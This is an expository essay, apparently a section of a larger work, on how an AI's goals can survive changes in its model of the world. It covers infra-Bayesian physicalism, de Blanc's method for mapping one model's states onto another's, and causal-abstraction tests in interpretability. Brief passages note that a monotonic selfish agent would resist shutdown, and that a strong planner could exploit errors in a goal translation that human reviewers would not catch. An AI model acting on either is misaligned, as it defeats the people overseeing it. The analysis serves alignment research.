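The Jeffrey–Bolker approach doesn't need a domain of complete physical states, but it also doesn't determine how an agent should revise its goal. Suppose an agent values a carbon atom at 8 and then learns that a quarter of carbon atoms belong to a previously unknown kind. It could value both kinds at 8, or the familiar kind at 10 and the new kind at 2, and either choice would satisfy the formula. A reviewer of Demski's essay complains that it only hints at a solution, because Demski doesn't explain what language the events are in or how observations should change their utilities. The reviewer also thinks a solution can keep utility functions,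 and cites infra-Bayesian physicalism as one that does.

### Physics that holds whatever lies beneath

Nobody knows what, if anything, lies beneath quantum fields, so premise 3 seems to threaten every goal about the physical world. Physicists have a standard reason to think that most of this ignorance is harmless. An effective theory describes what happens within a certain range of energies and distances. Physics at much smaller distances affects it mainly through a few constants, which physicists can measure without knowing where they come from. For example, quantum electrodynamics covers all of chemistry, and it continued to do so after physicists absorbed it into the standard model.

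As a rough rule, if unknown physics appears only above some energy Λ, ignoring it typically causes an error of order (E/Λ)² in predictions about a process at a much lower energy E, apart from changes to the measured constants. Chemical bonds involve a few electronvolts, and particle colliders have explored energies up to about 10¹² electronvolts, so new physics above that level would typically change chemistry by roughly one part in 10²³. Lighter unknown particles may also exist, but they would have to interact very weakly with ordinary matter to have escaped detection.

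A definition of diamond in terms of nuclei, electrons and bonds should still work after physicists discover whatever lies beneath quarks. It has to accurately describe the things the agent's goal mentions, but not at the most fundamental level.

This protects the definition but doesn't by itself solve the problem for an agent like AIXI-atomic. Classical atoms were a good approximation too, within their range. Suppose the agent could hold partial theories as well as complete universes. Hutter scores a partial theory by adding to its length the length of a table listing every observation it leaves out or gets wrong. The agent could then keep its theory of classical atoms and put the results of quantum experiments in the table. But the table would grow with every experiment, while the length of a program for the giant atomic computer would stay roughly fixed, so the giant computer would eventually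 score better. To avoid this, the agent needs hypotheses that can express quantum physics directly, and a way to find its old carbon atoms in them.

Hutter also argues that science needs a single fundamental theory, with all others as approximations to it. If two theories make different predictions where their ranges overlap, we need a way to decide between them, which quantum theory provided when the particle and wave theories conflicted over atoms. This is a good reason for an agent to keep improving its physics, but it doesn't show that people need the final theory before they can say what they want, since jewellers could tell diamond from glass long before anyone knew about electrons.

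Effective theories have limits, though, and a powerful agent might go beyond them. A definition that works for chemistry does not cover matter in the core of a neutron star, or matter that an AI produces at energies no one has explored. A goal that rewards the AI for making as much of something as possible may push it towards such cases.

### Pointing at a learned concept

Premise 4 seems to require a physical definition of everything people value. Nobody has such a definition of a person, yet people use the concept without trouble because they learned it from examples. An AI might learn it the same way. Its designers could then refer to the AI's concept instead of defining one.

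In the comments on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Roger Dearnaley argues that ontology identification is not a problem for language models, because their training text contains more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) expressed in human ontologies. Taylor replies that the best current methods depend heavily on human concepts, but that AI systems will eventually become more capable by using different and better ones.

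Both could be right, because a system could know exactly how people use the word "person" and still plan in terms of something else. A goal that refers to its concept of a person would then be usable only if the system could also apply that concept to the results of its plans.

Pointing also doesn't settle cases that people have never had to decide. In Arbital's example, redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would determine whether chimpanzees count, and so would incidentally settle a moral question. A learned concept may do the same. It will classify an unfamiliar kind of mind one way or the other, and the result may reflect accidents of the training examples rather than anything people would endorse. Final physics would not help, because the question could remain even if the facts about chimpanzee brains were perfectly clear.

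### Values that could turn on unsettled physics

Most everyday goals, such as a clean floor or a healthy patient, don't depend on open questions in physics. Goals that depend on how many copies of a person exist may be an exception. Müller mentions that eternal inflation, a theory of the early universe, may have made the universe so large that it contains many copies of every observer. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches, one for each possible outcome of a measurement, and a person may have successors in many of them.

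Suppose one agent wants as many happy lives as possible, and another wants as many different happy lives as possible. If no two lives are copies of each other, the agents agree about everything. If every possible life already occurs somewhere, creating another happy person achieves something for the first agent but nothing for the second. We could learn from physics which situation we are in, but not which agent has the better goal. Still, people might not notice that they had to choose between the goals until they learned from physics that the copies exist.

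Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes a formula for how much weight one mind should give to the welfare of another. He applies Hutter's idea of localisation to the complete state of a brain, and derives a weight roughly proportional to

2^(−K(b|a))

where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces mind-state b when given mind-state a. An exact copy needs almost no further description, so it gets the greatest weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, but the formula holds only up to a constant factor, so small differences in length mean nothing. It also implies that people should care less about minds unlike their own, which many would reject.

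A larger universe need not change any decision, even for someone who counts every copy equally. Suppose an agent can help either five people or three, and N copies of the agent face the same choice and decide alike. The totals are 5N and 3N, so helping five is better for any finite N. If N is infinite, both totals are infinite and the comparison fails. A goal that adds up welfare over the entire universe therefore depends on whether the universe is finite, which cosmologists have not settled. An agent that counted only the people it could affect itself would compare five with three whether or not the universe is finite.

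## Choosing one ontology meant to fit any universe

Designers who don't know the final physics could define a goal over something that every possible physics has in common. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed using computation for this. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is probably the most developed attempt to state goals without knowing what the universe is made of. Under the theory, value depends only on which computations the universe runs and what they output.

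Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something physical depends on its output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. The universe runs this computation if anyone works it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. By the same standard, a living brain runs a vast computation that turns sights and sounds into the person's responses. One form of computationalism is the view that people and other valuable things are computations, whatever they are made of.

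### From physics to computations

The theory has four main parts:

- Γ is the set of "computational universes". Each member assigns an output to every program. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent doesn't know which, because it can't run every program.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states, or complete histories, of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world with quantum fields and another with tennis balls.
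- A joint belief over Γ × Φ connects the two. For example, it may include the belief that the number on a screen is the output of a certain program.
- The bridge transform turns this joint belief into a belief about which facts about computations the physical world contains.

The bridge transform represents those physical facts by α, the subset of Γ containing every computational universe compatible with them. The universe is running a program if the program's output is the same in every member of α, and is not fully running it if the output differs between members.

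The agent can then discard Φ. Its goal is a loss function L(y, α), where y is the correct member of Γ, α is a subset of Γ, and lower values are better. The theory's ontology for goals is 2^Γ × Γ (2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ), restricted to pairs in which α contains y. This ontology stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics.

### Two programs and a lamp

Suppose program A tests whether one very large number is prime, and program B tests another. Each outputs 1 for "prime" and 0 for "not prime". Γ has four members, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is A's output and the second is B's. Someone runs A on a computer connected to a lamp, which lights up only if A outputs 1. Nobody runs B. Φ has two states, lit and dark.

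The agent knows how the lamp works but nothing about the numbers. Its belief therefore allows four combinations: 00 and 01 with the lamp dark, and 10 and 11 with the lamp lit.

Suppose the correct outputs are 10, so the lamp is lit. For every α that contains 10, the bridge transform replaces 10 with each of the other members of α, leaves the lamp lit, and checks whether the agent's belief allowed the resulting combination.

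| α | Result of the replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| {00, 10} | 00 with the lamp lit, which the belief rules out | Rejected |
| {10, 11} | 11 with the lamp lit, which the belief allows | Accepted: A runs and B does not |
| {10} | Nothing to replace | Accepted: A and B both run |

The universe runs a program when different outputs would make the physical world look different, as Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The five other candidates all fail because they contain 00 or 01. The agent can conclude that A is running, but not whether B is.

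Whether a universe runs A can also be a matter of probability. Suppose a faulty lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if A outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if A outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "dark", a total of 0.3. Subtracting this from 1 gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs A.

### Why the theory uses sets of probabilities

An ordinary Bayesian agent would assign a single probability to each of the four combinations, say 1/4. If B isn't running, the agent should be able to change B's output from 1 to 0 wherever it occurs and still have an acceptable belief. But this change would raise the probability of "10 and lit" from 1/4 to 1/2, which contradicts the original belief. The test fails for every α with more than one member, so under the bridge transform the universe counts as running both programs, although nobody has run B.

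Kosoy and Appel avoid this by representing a belief as a set of probability distributions, including some whose probabilities add up to less than one. If the set contains every way of assigning probabilities to the outputs, it already contains the altered distribution, so B can count as not running. An agent with no single probability for an event has what is called Knightian uncertainty about it. The agent handles this uncertainty by choosing the policy whose worst expected loss across the set is lowest.

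Sets of distributions also help with the problem of Soares's predictor, which could not model any universe that contained it. A set can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a simple rule, while the odd-numbered bits match none of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn even the simple rule, because the odd bits interfere with its updating. A hypothesis that covers only the even bits avoids this problem.

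### How the agent finds itself

AIXI's hypotheses need a bridge rule as well as laws of physics. Hutter estimated that locating an observer adds few bits, but Kosoy points out that a rival hypothesis even a hundred bits shorter gets 2^100 times as much weight.

She worries that intelligent beings in another universe could exploit this. They might simulate our AI and write the results somewhere very easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of certain particles. The AI could become almost certain that it was in their simulation, which would let them control its predictions.

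Bridge rules also make some odd hypotheses too simple to state. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel is black is only slightly longer than ordinary physics if it is stated in terms of pixels, but it would be extremely complicated in terms of particles, because nothing in fundamental physics singles out that camera.

A physicalist agent instead looks for its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares what would happen if its program responded to a red room by lifting its left hand with what would happen if it responded by lifting its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts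 a red room without needing a separate rule about cameras.

Kosoy and Appel also considered a more obvious way to handle goals: having every hypothesis include a map from its physical states to the things people value. They decided against it because the map would be another bridge rule. It would make it simple to specify a hypothesis in which, for instance, a constant of physics doubles whenever all paperclips are red.

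### Stating a goal as a computation

To define a goal about diamonds, the designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as classical chemistry or quantum mechanics without relativity. They write a program that calculates how any state in that theory changes over time. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it, and the loss function rewards the diamonds in it. Different definitions of diamond may agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel don't think any of them is uniquely right.

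They work out the details for cellular automata such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. An agent there might want as many gliders (small patterns that move across the grid) as possible. They give only a sketch for diamonds, and they leave open what to do if the chosen theory of physics involves chance.

Unlike AIXI-atomic, the agent can believe in quarks without changing the domain of its goal. But it still needs to find that a universe of quarks runs the computations named in the goal. Real atoms behave slightly differently from simulated classical atoms, so the universe might not run the classical program exactly. If it doesn't, the agent may find no diamonds in the world it believes in, as AIXI-atomic did. Kosoy and Appel suggest treating the gaps in an incomplete theory as Knightian uncertainty. This might let an approximate theory match the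 world, but they don't demonstrate it for any real theory of matter.

The scheme also requires that real physical theories can be expressed as beliefs over Γ × Φ, and quantum mechanics is a test of this. Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched a way to do it. In her sketch, every measurable quantity has a value, with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops this approach with examples and theorems, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

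### What has been solved and what has been moved

A reader asked Kosoy how the set of physical states was supposed to solve ontology identification. She replied that it wasn't, and that the theory's solution is to assert that 2^Γ × Γ is the correct ontology and then supply methods for translating other ontologies into it.

If Kosoy is right, designers can specify the domain of a goal without a final theory of physics, and that domain is the same for different agents. Ogren points out that ordinary agents with different sensors and actions have goals defined over different things, so it is hard to say what it would mean for two of them to want the same thing. For physicalist agents, it means having the same loss function. Kosoy also suggests that facts about computations could serve as a shared standard of truth when an AI tells people what it knows.

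But the theory doesn't provide a bridging account, the link between physics and human concepts. The designers still have to say which computations contain a person or a pain, though they no longer have to say which arrangements of particles do. They can start from a chemistry textbook to define diamonds, but for human values, Kosoy and Appel suggest starting from a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, which nobody knows how to write as a program.

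Some goals can't be translated at all. The theory makes no distinction between a thing and a simulation of it, so an agent built to make diamonds would be equally satisfied with simulated ones, even if people wanted real ones. Filan describes one world that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical world, and another that runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum world. Kosoy agrees that a physicalist agent can't prefer one to the other. She finds this liberating in one respect, because anyone who values trees and happy people needn't worry about whether the universe is ultimately made of strings. But someone who thinks that experience depends on what a brain is made of couldn't express that view in the loss function.

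The agent also cannot care how many exact copies of a computation exist. Kosoy doubts that the number is well defined. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one that has thicker wires. The theory therefore includes an answer to the question of copies that physics left open. It can represent the goal of having many happy lives only if the lives are different, not identical.

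It also may not be an objective fact that "the universe runs this program". If an agent's hypothesis asserts some fact about computations, the bridge transform always counts that fact as present in the physical world, so whether the universe runs a program seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the world, and once it has learned the fact, its physical memory depends on that fact. They don't claim this settles the matter, and they would like a theorem showing that different agents will agree.

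### The monotonicity principle

The main objection to the theory comes from the last row of the table, where the bridge transform accepted {10}. The transform always accepts the possibility that every program is running, so an agent can be certain that a program is running but never certain that it isn't.

Suppose B simulates a person in severe pain, and the agent assigns a loss of 5 if B runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can install a second lamp, which would display B's output, or leave things alone. Installing the lamp makes B run, so the loss is 5. If the agent leaves things alone, B may be running anyway, and because the agent plans for the worst case, it counts the loss as 5 here too. Its wish to prevent the pain therefore doesn't affect its choice. If B simulated a happy person and the losses were reversed, the agent would install the lamp to guarantee that B ran.

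Kosoy and Appel therefore require loss functions to obey a monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never count as worse if the outputs stay the same. Kosoy gives the example of an agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle lets the agent prefer either colour, but it must rate having neither experience as no better than any alternative, and having both as no worse.

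The requirement follows from the goal of letting agents improve their description of the world indefinitely. A description in terms of quantum fields might leave out finer structure, which might be running other programs. Kosoy says that, for all a physicalist agent knows, this structure could even encode large numbers of suffering people.

Most people's preferences violate the monotonicity principle. They can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist, but a monotonic agent must rank the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. It also can't regard the creation of a separate world as bad, whatever happens there. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

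Kosoy and Appel call this odd and suggest several possible responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. The formalism may be wrong. An agent that doesn't want to survive at any cost may simply doubt that death is the end. Another possibility is that people should accept the consequences.

They also argue that the practical harm might be limited. An AI that learned a person's goals and made them monotonic would mainly go wrong when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, and by then a great deal would already have gone wrong. But they mention a more worrying case, in which an AI tries to compromise between several users by making a separate world for each. One user's world might contain atrocities against a copy of another user, and the AI would fail to count those atrocities as bad.

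### Ogren's revision

Ogren presents a way to remove the monotonicity principle, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The revision keeps the rule that, under any hypothesis, a program's output can be certain only if the universe runs the program, but it replaces the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls "liberal", with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the new transform keeps only the largest acceptable sets α, which correspond to the fewest running computations.

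In the lamp example, the conservative transform keeps {10, 11} and drops {10}. The agent concludes that B is not running. If B would simulate a person in pain, the loss is now 0 for leaving things alone and 5 for installing the second lamp, so the agent leaves things alone. The agent can also have a wider range of selfish goals than in the original theory, which covered only selfish agents that judged an outcome by how well their best-off copy did.

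The revision loses a property of the original transform, under which narrowing a belief about computations and physics could never add a possibility to the result. Ogren gives a counterexample for the revised, "conservative" transform. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and the physical universe has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, its belief is as vague as possible, yet the conservative transform implies that the program is definitely not running, and so that computation and physics are unconnected. If the agent then narrows its belief to "the output is 1", the transform implies that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

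The conservative agent thus presumes that a program isn't running unless its hypothesis gives a reason it must be. This presumption is closer to how people think about suffering hidden beneath quantum fields, but the agent hasn't discovered that the program isn't running. Kosoy thinks the old principle still holds for learning, in that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

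Ogren thinks the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Nobody has proved general bounds on how much worse a physicalist agent would do than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy expects some simple bounds to hold if the agent can run an experiment that identifies its universe with almost no loss. Without such results, the theory specifies what an agent's goal would be about, but gives little reason to think the agent could learn enough to achieve it.

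## Mapping the states of one model onto another

Kosoy and Appel translate every model into one fixed ontology. A more modest approach maps two particular models directly onto each other. Designers write the goal in a model they understand. When the agent adopts a new model, a procedure matches the new states to the old ones and uses the matches to translate the goal into the new model. De Blanc proposed such a procedure for models with a finite number of states.

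### De Blanc's method

The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations, because the agent keeps the same body. In each model, a matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities for action x, and a matrix A holds the observation probabilities. Each column corresponds to one current state and sums to 1. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

The translation is a map φ from new states to old states. It is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, so a new state can be partly like one old state and partly like another. If U is the utility function on the old states, the translated utility function is U∘φ ("first φ, then U"):

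(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r)

where s is a new state and the sum runs over all old states r.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same model with the states renamed, φ should be the renaming.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a renaming.

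He argues that two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other. This is plausible for small corrections to a model, but less so for the change from classical to quantum physics, his own example of an ontological crisis.

To measure how close φ comes to a renaming, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. He then borrows bisimulation from computer science, where it means that each of two systems can simulate the other. An action's effect in the new model can be predicted by translating the present state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Corresponding states should also give similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

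De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. If P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives probability 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

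Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

This formula follows de Blanc's verbal description rather than his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the observation terms. The matrix dimensions don't allow those products. For example, A₀ outputs observations, but φ⁻¹ takes states as input.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

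De Blanc looked for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
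| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. Multiplying a goal by this matrix translates it:

| Goal | Old utilities | Translated utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Stand away from both ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |

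The goal "stand at the right end" translates cleanly, as de Blanc reports, but "stand in the second cell" does not. The old second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and in the new corridor those descriptions fit different cells. The old goal doesn't determine which description mattered. Under the map, new cell 2 gets the full score and new cell 3 gets about half, so the agent will go to cell 2. If its owner wanted it two steps from a door at the right end, it will stand in the wrong place.

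The clean result is also weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so the designers could have written the goal of being there in terms of observations. Any φ that makes A₀φ match A₁ will correctly translate a goal that depends only on what the agent would see in each state. But de Blanc wanted a method for goals that go beyond observations. One example is standing in the second cell, which the agent's sensor can't distinguish from the third.

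The other map, φ⁻¹, sends the old end cells to the new end cells. It sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with 0.270 and to new cell 1 with 0.014. It sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with 0.283 and to new cell 1 with 0.001.

De Blanc says that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so that a round trip between the models loses little information. This is fair for a trip that starts in the old model. The four old cells return to themselves with probabilities 1, 0.851, 0.855 and 1. (De Blanc prints a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 returns as old cell 1. The two maps actually give 0.001, and with the printed figure the column would add up to 1.136.)

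For a round trip that starts in the new model, the probabilities that each state returns as itself are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. The old model has only four states, so the trip cannot keep all five new states distinct. The middle state is more likely to return as its left neighbour (0.360) or its right neighbour (0.355) than as itself.

The loss affects predictions too. If the agent moves right from the new middle cell, it will certainly reach new cell 4. A prediction made through the old model gives new cell 4 a probability of 0.360 and the right end 0.496. The divergence for this column is about 1.5 bits. The old model was wrong about the length of the corridor, so no choice of maps could make it simulate the new one perfectly.

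### What a good fit leaves open

De Blanc's method would define "clean" in the vacuum robot's dust model as fewer than twenty grains, because that is when the sensor reads "clean" and the two models have to agree about observations. This definition comes from the sensor, though, and an owner with a dust allergy might have wanted no grains at all.

If a model has a symmetry, fit alone may not determine the goal. Suppose the robot's world also contains a coin in a sealed box. The robot can turn the box over but never sees the coin, and its goal is to keep the coin heads up. The new model also contains the coin but has different names for its two states. One map matches heads with heads, and another matches heads with tails. Both maps reproduce every transition and observation, yet they give the robot opposite goals. De Blanc's first requirement rules out using the names to choose between the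 maps.

Size is a practical obstacle. If each of the robot's ten squares can hold from 0 to 39 grains, the new model has about 10¹⁷ states, and φ has about 10²¹ entries. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states vary continuously.

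### Three ways to use a human goal

Suppose an AI has somehow learned the ontology people use, their utility function over it, and how they tend to choose. It could plan in three ways:

1. It could imitate people, doing whatever it predicts a person would do.
2. It could search for the plan that scores highest according to the human ontology and utility function.
3. It could search for the plan that scores highest according to its own ontology and the translated utility function, U∘φ.

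Imitation needs no translation, but it gives up most of the advantage of a more capable agent. Searching within the human ontology can do better when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI might find settings for a thousand switches that satisfy a long list of conditions, while a person could only check the answer. This method still relies on human predictions. An AI could correct those predictions without revealing the states of its own model, but it would have to express every correction in human terms.

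The third method makes full use of the AI's better predictions, and it is the only one that requires φ. It requires φ to be extremely reliable, because a search through every possible history may find the one bad history that φ maps to a good one.

A map's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to use. Suppose φ makes random errors, scoring a bad outcome above every good one for one plan in a million. An AI that chooses the highest-scoring of a hundred plans has about a 0.01 per cent chance of encountering such an error. An AI that searches ten million has a 99.995 per cent chance, and it will then choose a faulty plan because that plan has the highest score.

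Because plans have uncertain results, a wrongly scored history matters only if some plan makes it fairly likely. But real errors probably cluster in situations unlike those people used to test the map, rather than occurring at random, and a capable planner can reach more of those situations than its designers can.

Some of the concepts φ must translate are also much harder to match than diamonds or clean floors. People want to keep control over their own lives, so a history in which the AI manipulates them should map to one in which they have little autonomy. But autonomy is partly a moral concept, and an AI might predict human behaviour very well without any variable that corresponds to it.

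People could inspect the AI's plan before it acts. If they predict the results with their own model, they may miss important consequences. If the AI predicts the results and translates them into human terms with φ, people may notice that it has misunderstood what they want. But they won't notice a mistake in φ itself, because a bad history that φ maps to a good one will look good to them too.

An AI with several candidate maps could hedge by using a vote weighted by each map's probability, but this fails if most of the weight is on bad maps. It could instead accept only plans that are at least as good as shutting down under every map. That rule is safer, but it protects people only if at least one map is right about the danger, and it may leave the AI with nothing useful to do.

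### Testing a map by intervention

De Blanc's method treats each state as a single unit. People usually care about parts of a state, such as whether a particular square is clean, so a stricter test checks whether each part has its own counterpart in the other model. Causal abstraction is a theory of such tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

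A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An intervention overrides some of the rules and sets those variables by hand. Let L be a detailed model, such as a neural network whose variables are its neurons, and let H be a simpler one, such as an algorithm that people understand. The test uses two maps. One, τ, translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and the other, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The models match exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

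τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Constructive abstraction, a form of the theory, also requires each variable of H to have its own group of L's variables. The groups may not overlap, but some of L's variables may belong to none of them.

The vacuum robot shows how a plausible map can fail. Suppose sucking removes 15 grains of dust, so a square with 25 grains becomes clean but one with 50 stays dirty. Both squares count as "dirty" in the old model, so no fixed rule in that model can correctly predict what sucking does to both. Demski and Garrabrant expect such mismatches to be normal and warn that models at different levels may seriously contradict each other. Researchers therefore measure, in practice, how often two models agree.

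Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measurement with a task about four shapes, split into two pairs. The correct answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether a network does the same, researchers choose the neurons that supposedly hold the result for the first pair. They run the network on one input, called the base, but replace those neurons' values with their values from another input, called the source.

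Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "false". The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair is unequal. If the chosen neurons hold the first comparison, the swap makes both pairs count as unequal, and the network should now answer "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that matches the algorithm on every swap. Three shapes give 81 inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources.

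Trained networks usually spread each piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which two neurons hold two inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron holds a mix of both inputs, and rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates them. A method called distributed alignment search learns such a rotation through training. In a network trained on the shapes task, it found a rotation that reveals the pair-comparing algorithm, which a search for separate groups of neurons had failed to find.

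### Passing the test in more than one way

More than one map may pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given detailed model can be aligned with a given simple one in more than one way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one.

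*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the problem with a circuit that solves the shapes task using two internal wires. One wire carries the result for the first pair, and the other carries the final answer. No wire carries the result for the second pair, but anyone can recover it by comparing the two wires. This relabelling is reversible, so in a loose sense the circuit contains the algorithm that compares each pair separately. However, changing only the first comparison requires fixing one wire's value and rewriting the rule for the other.

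Geiger, Harding and Icard define what it means for a system to implement a computation, given a chosen class of translations, such as the linear ones. Under their definition, whether a circuit uses a particular algorithm depends on which translations we allow.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a naive definition makes it far too easy for a physical system to count as implementing a computation, because someone can always invent a mapping from the system's states to the computation's. David Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must also have the right parts and the right causal relations between them.

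Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that causal tests do not remove the problem if the maps are unrestricted. They prove that any algorithm for a task matches any neural network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every possible output can result from some state of each layer.
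- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map itself can perform the computation that is being attributed to the network. Each layer's state identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and calculate the value the algorithm would have at that point. After an intervention, the map can supply a layer state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect, but it reveals almost nothing about how the network solved the task. The theorem covers only interventions that use values the models can produce from actual inputs, which are the kind researchers normally test.

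Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps. On the shapes task, rotations worked well in a network's early layers but much less well in the third, which might suggest that the two comparisons are easy to find only in the early layers. More flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, and they reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

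The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training.

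Not every match was easy to find. One proposed algorithm for the shapes task copied the first shape before calculating the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still not flexible enough. They also acknowledge that some of the theorem's assumptions can fail in real networks. But the untrained models show that a high score alone is not evidence that a network has learned an algorithm.

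### Restrictions that restore content

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. There is also reason to expect useful information to be stored linearly, since later parts of a system can then read it easily. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols this way. A linear map would miss a concept stored non-linearly, so failing to find a concept with a linear map does not prove that it is absent.

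Linear maps can also make a feature appear to control behaviour that it doesn't affect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the network, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, and make gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular.

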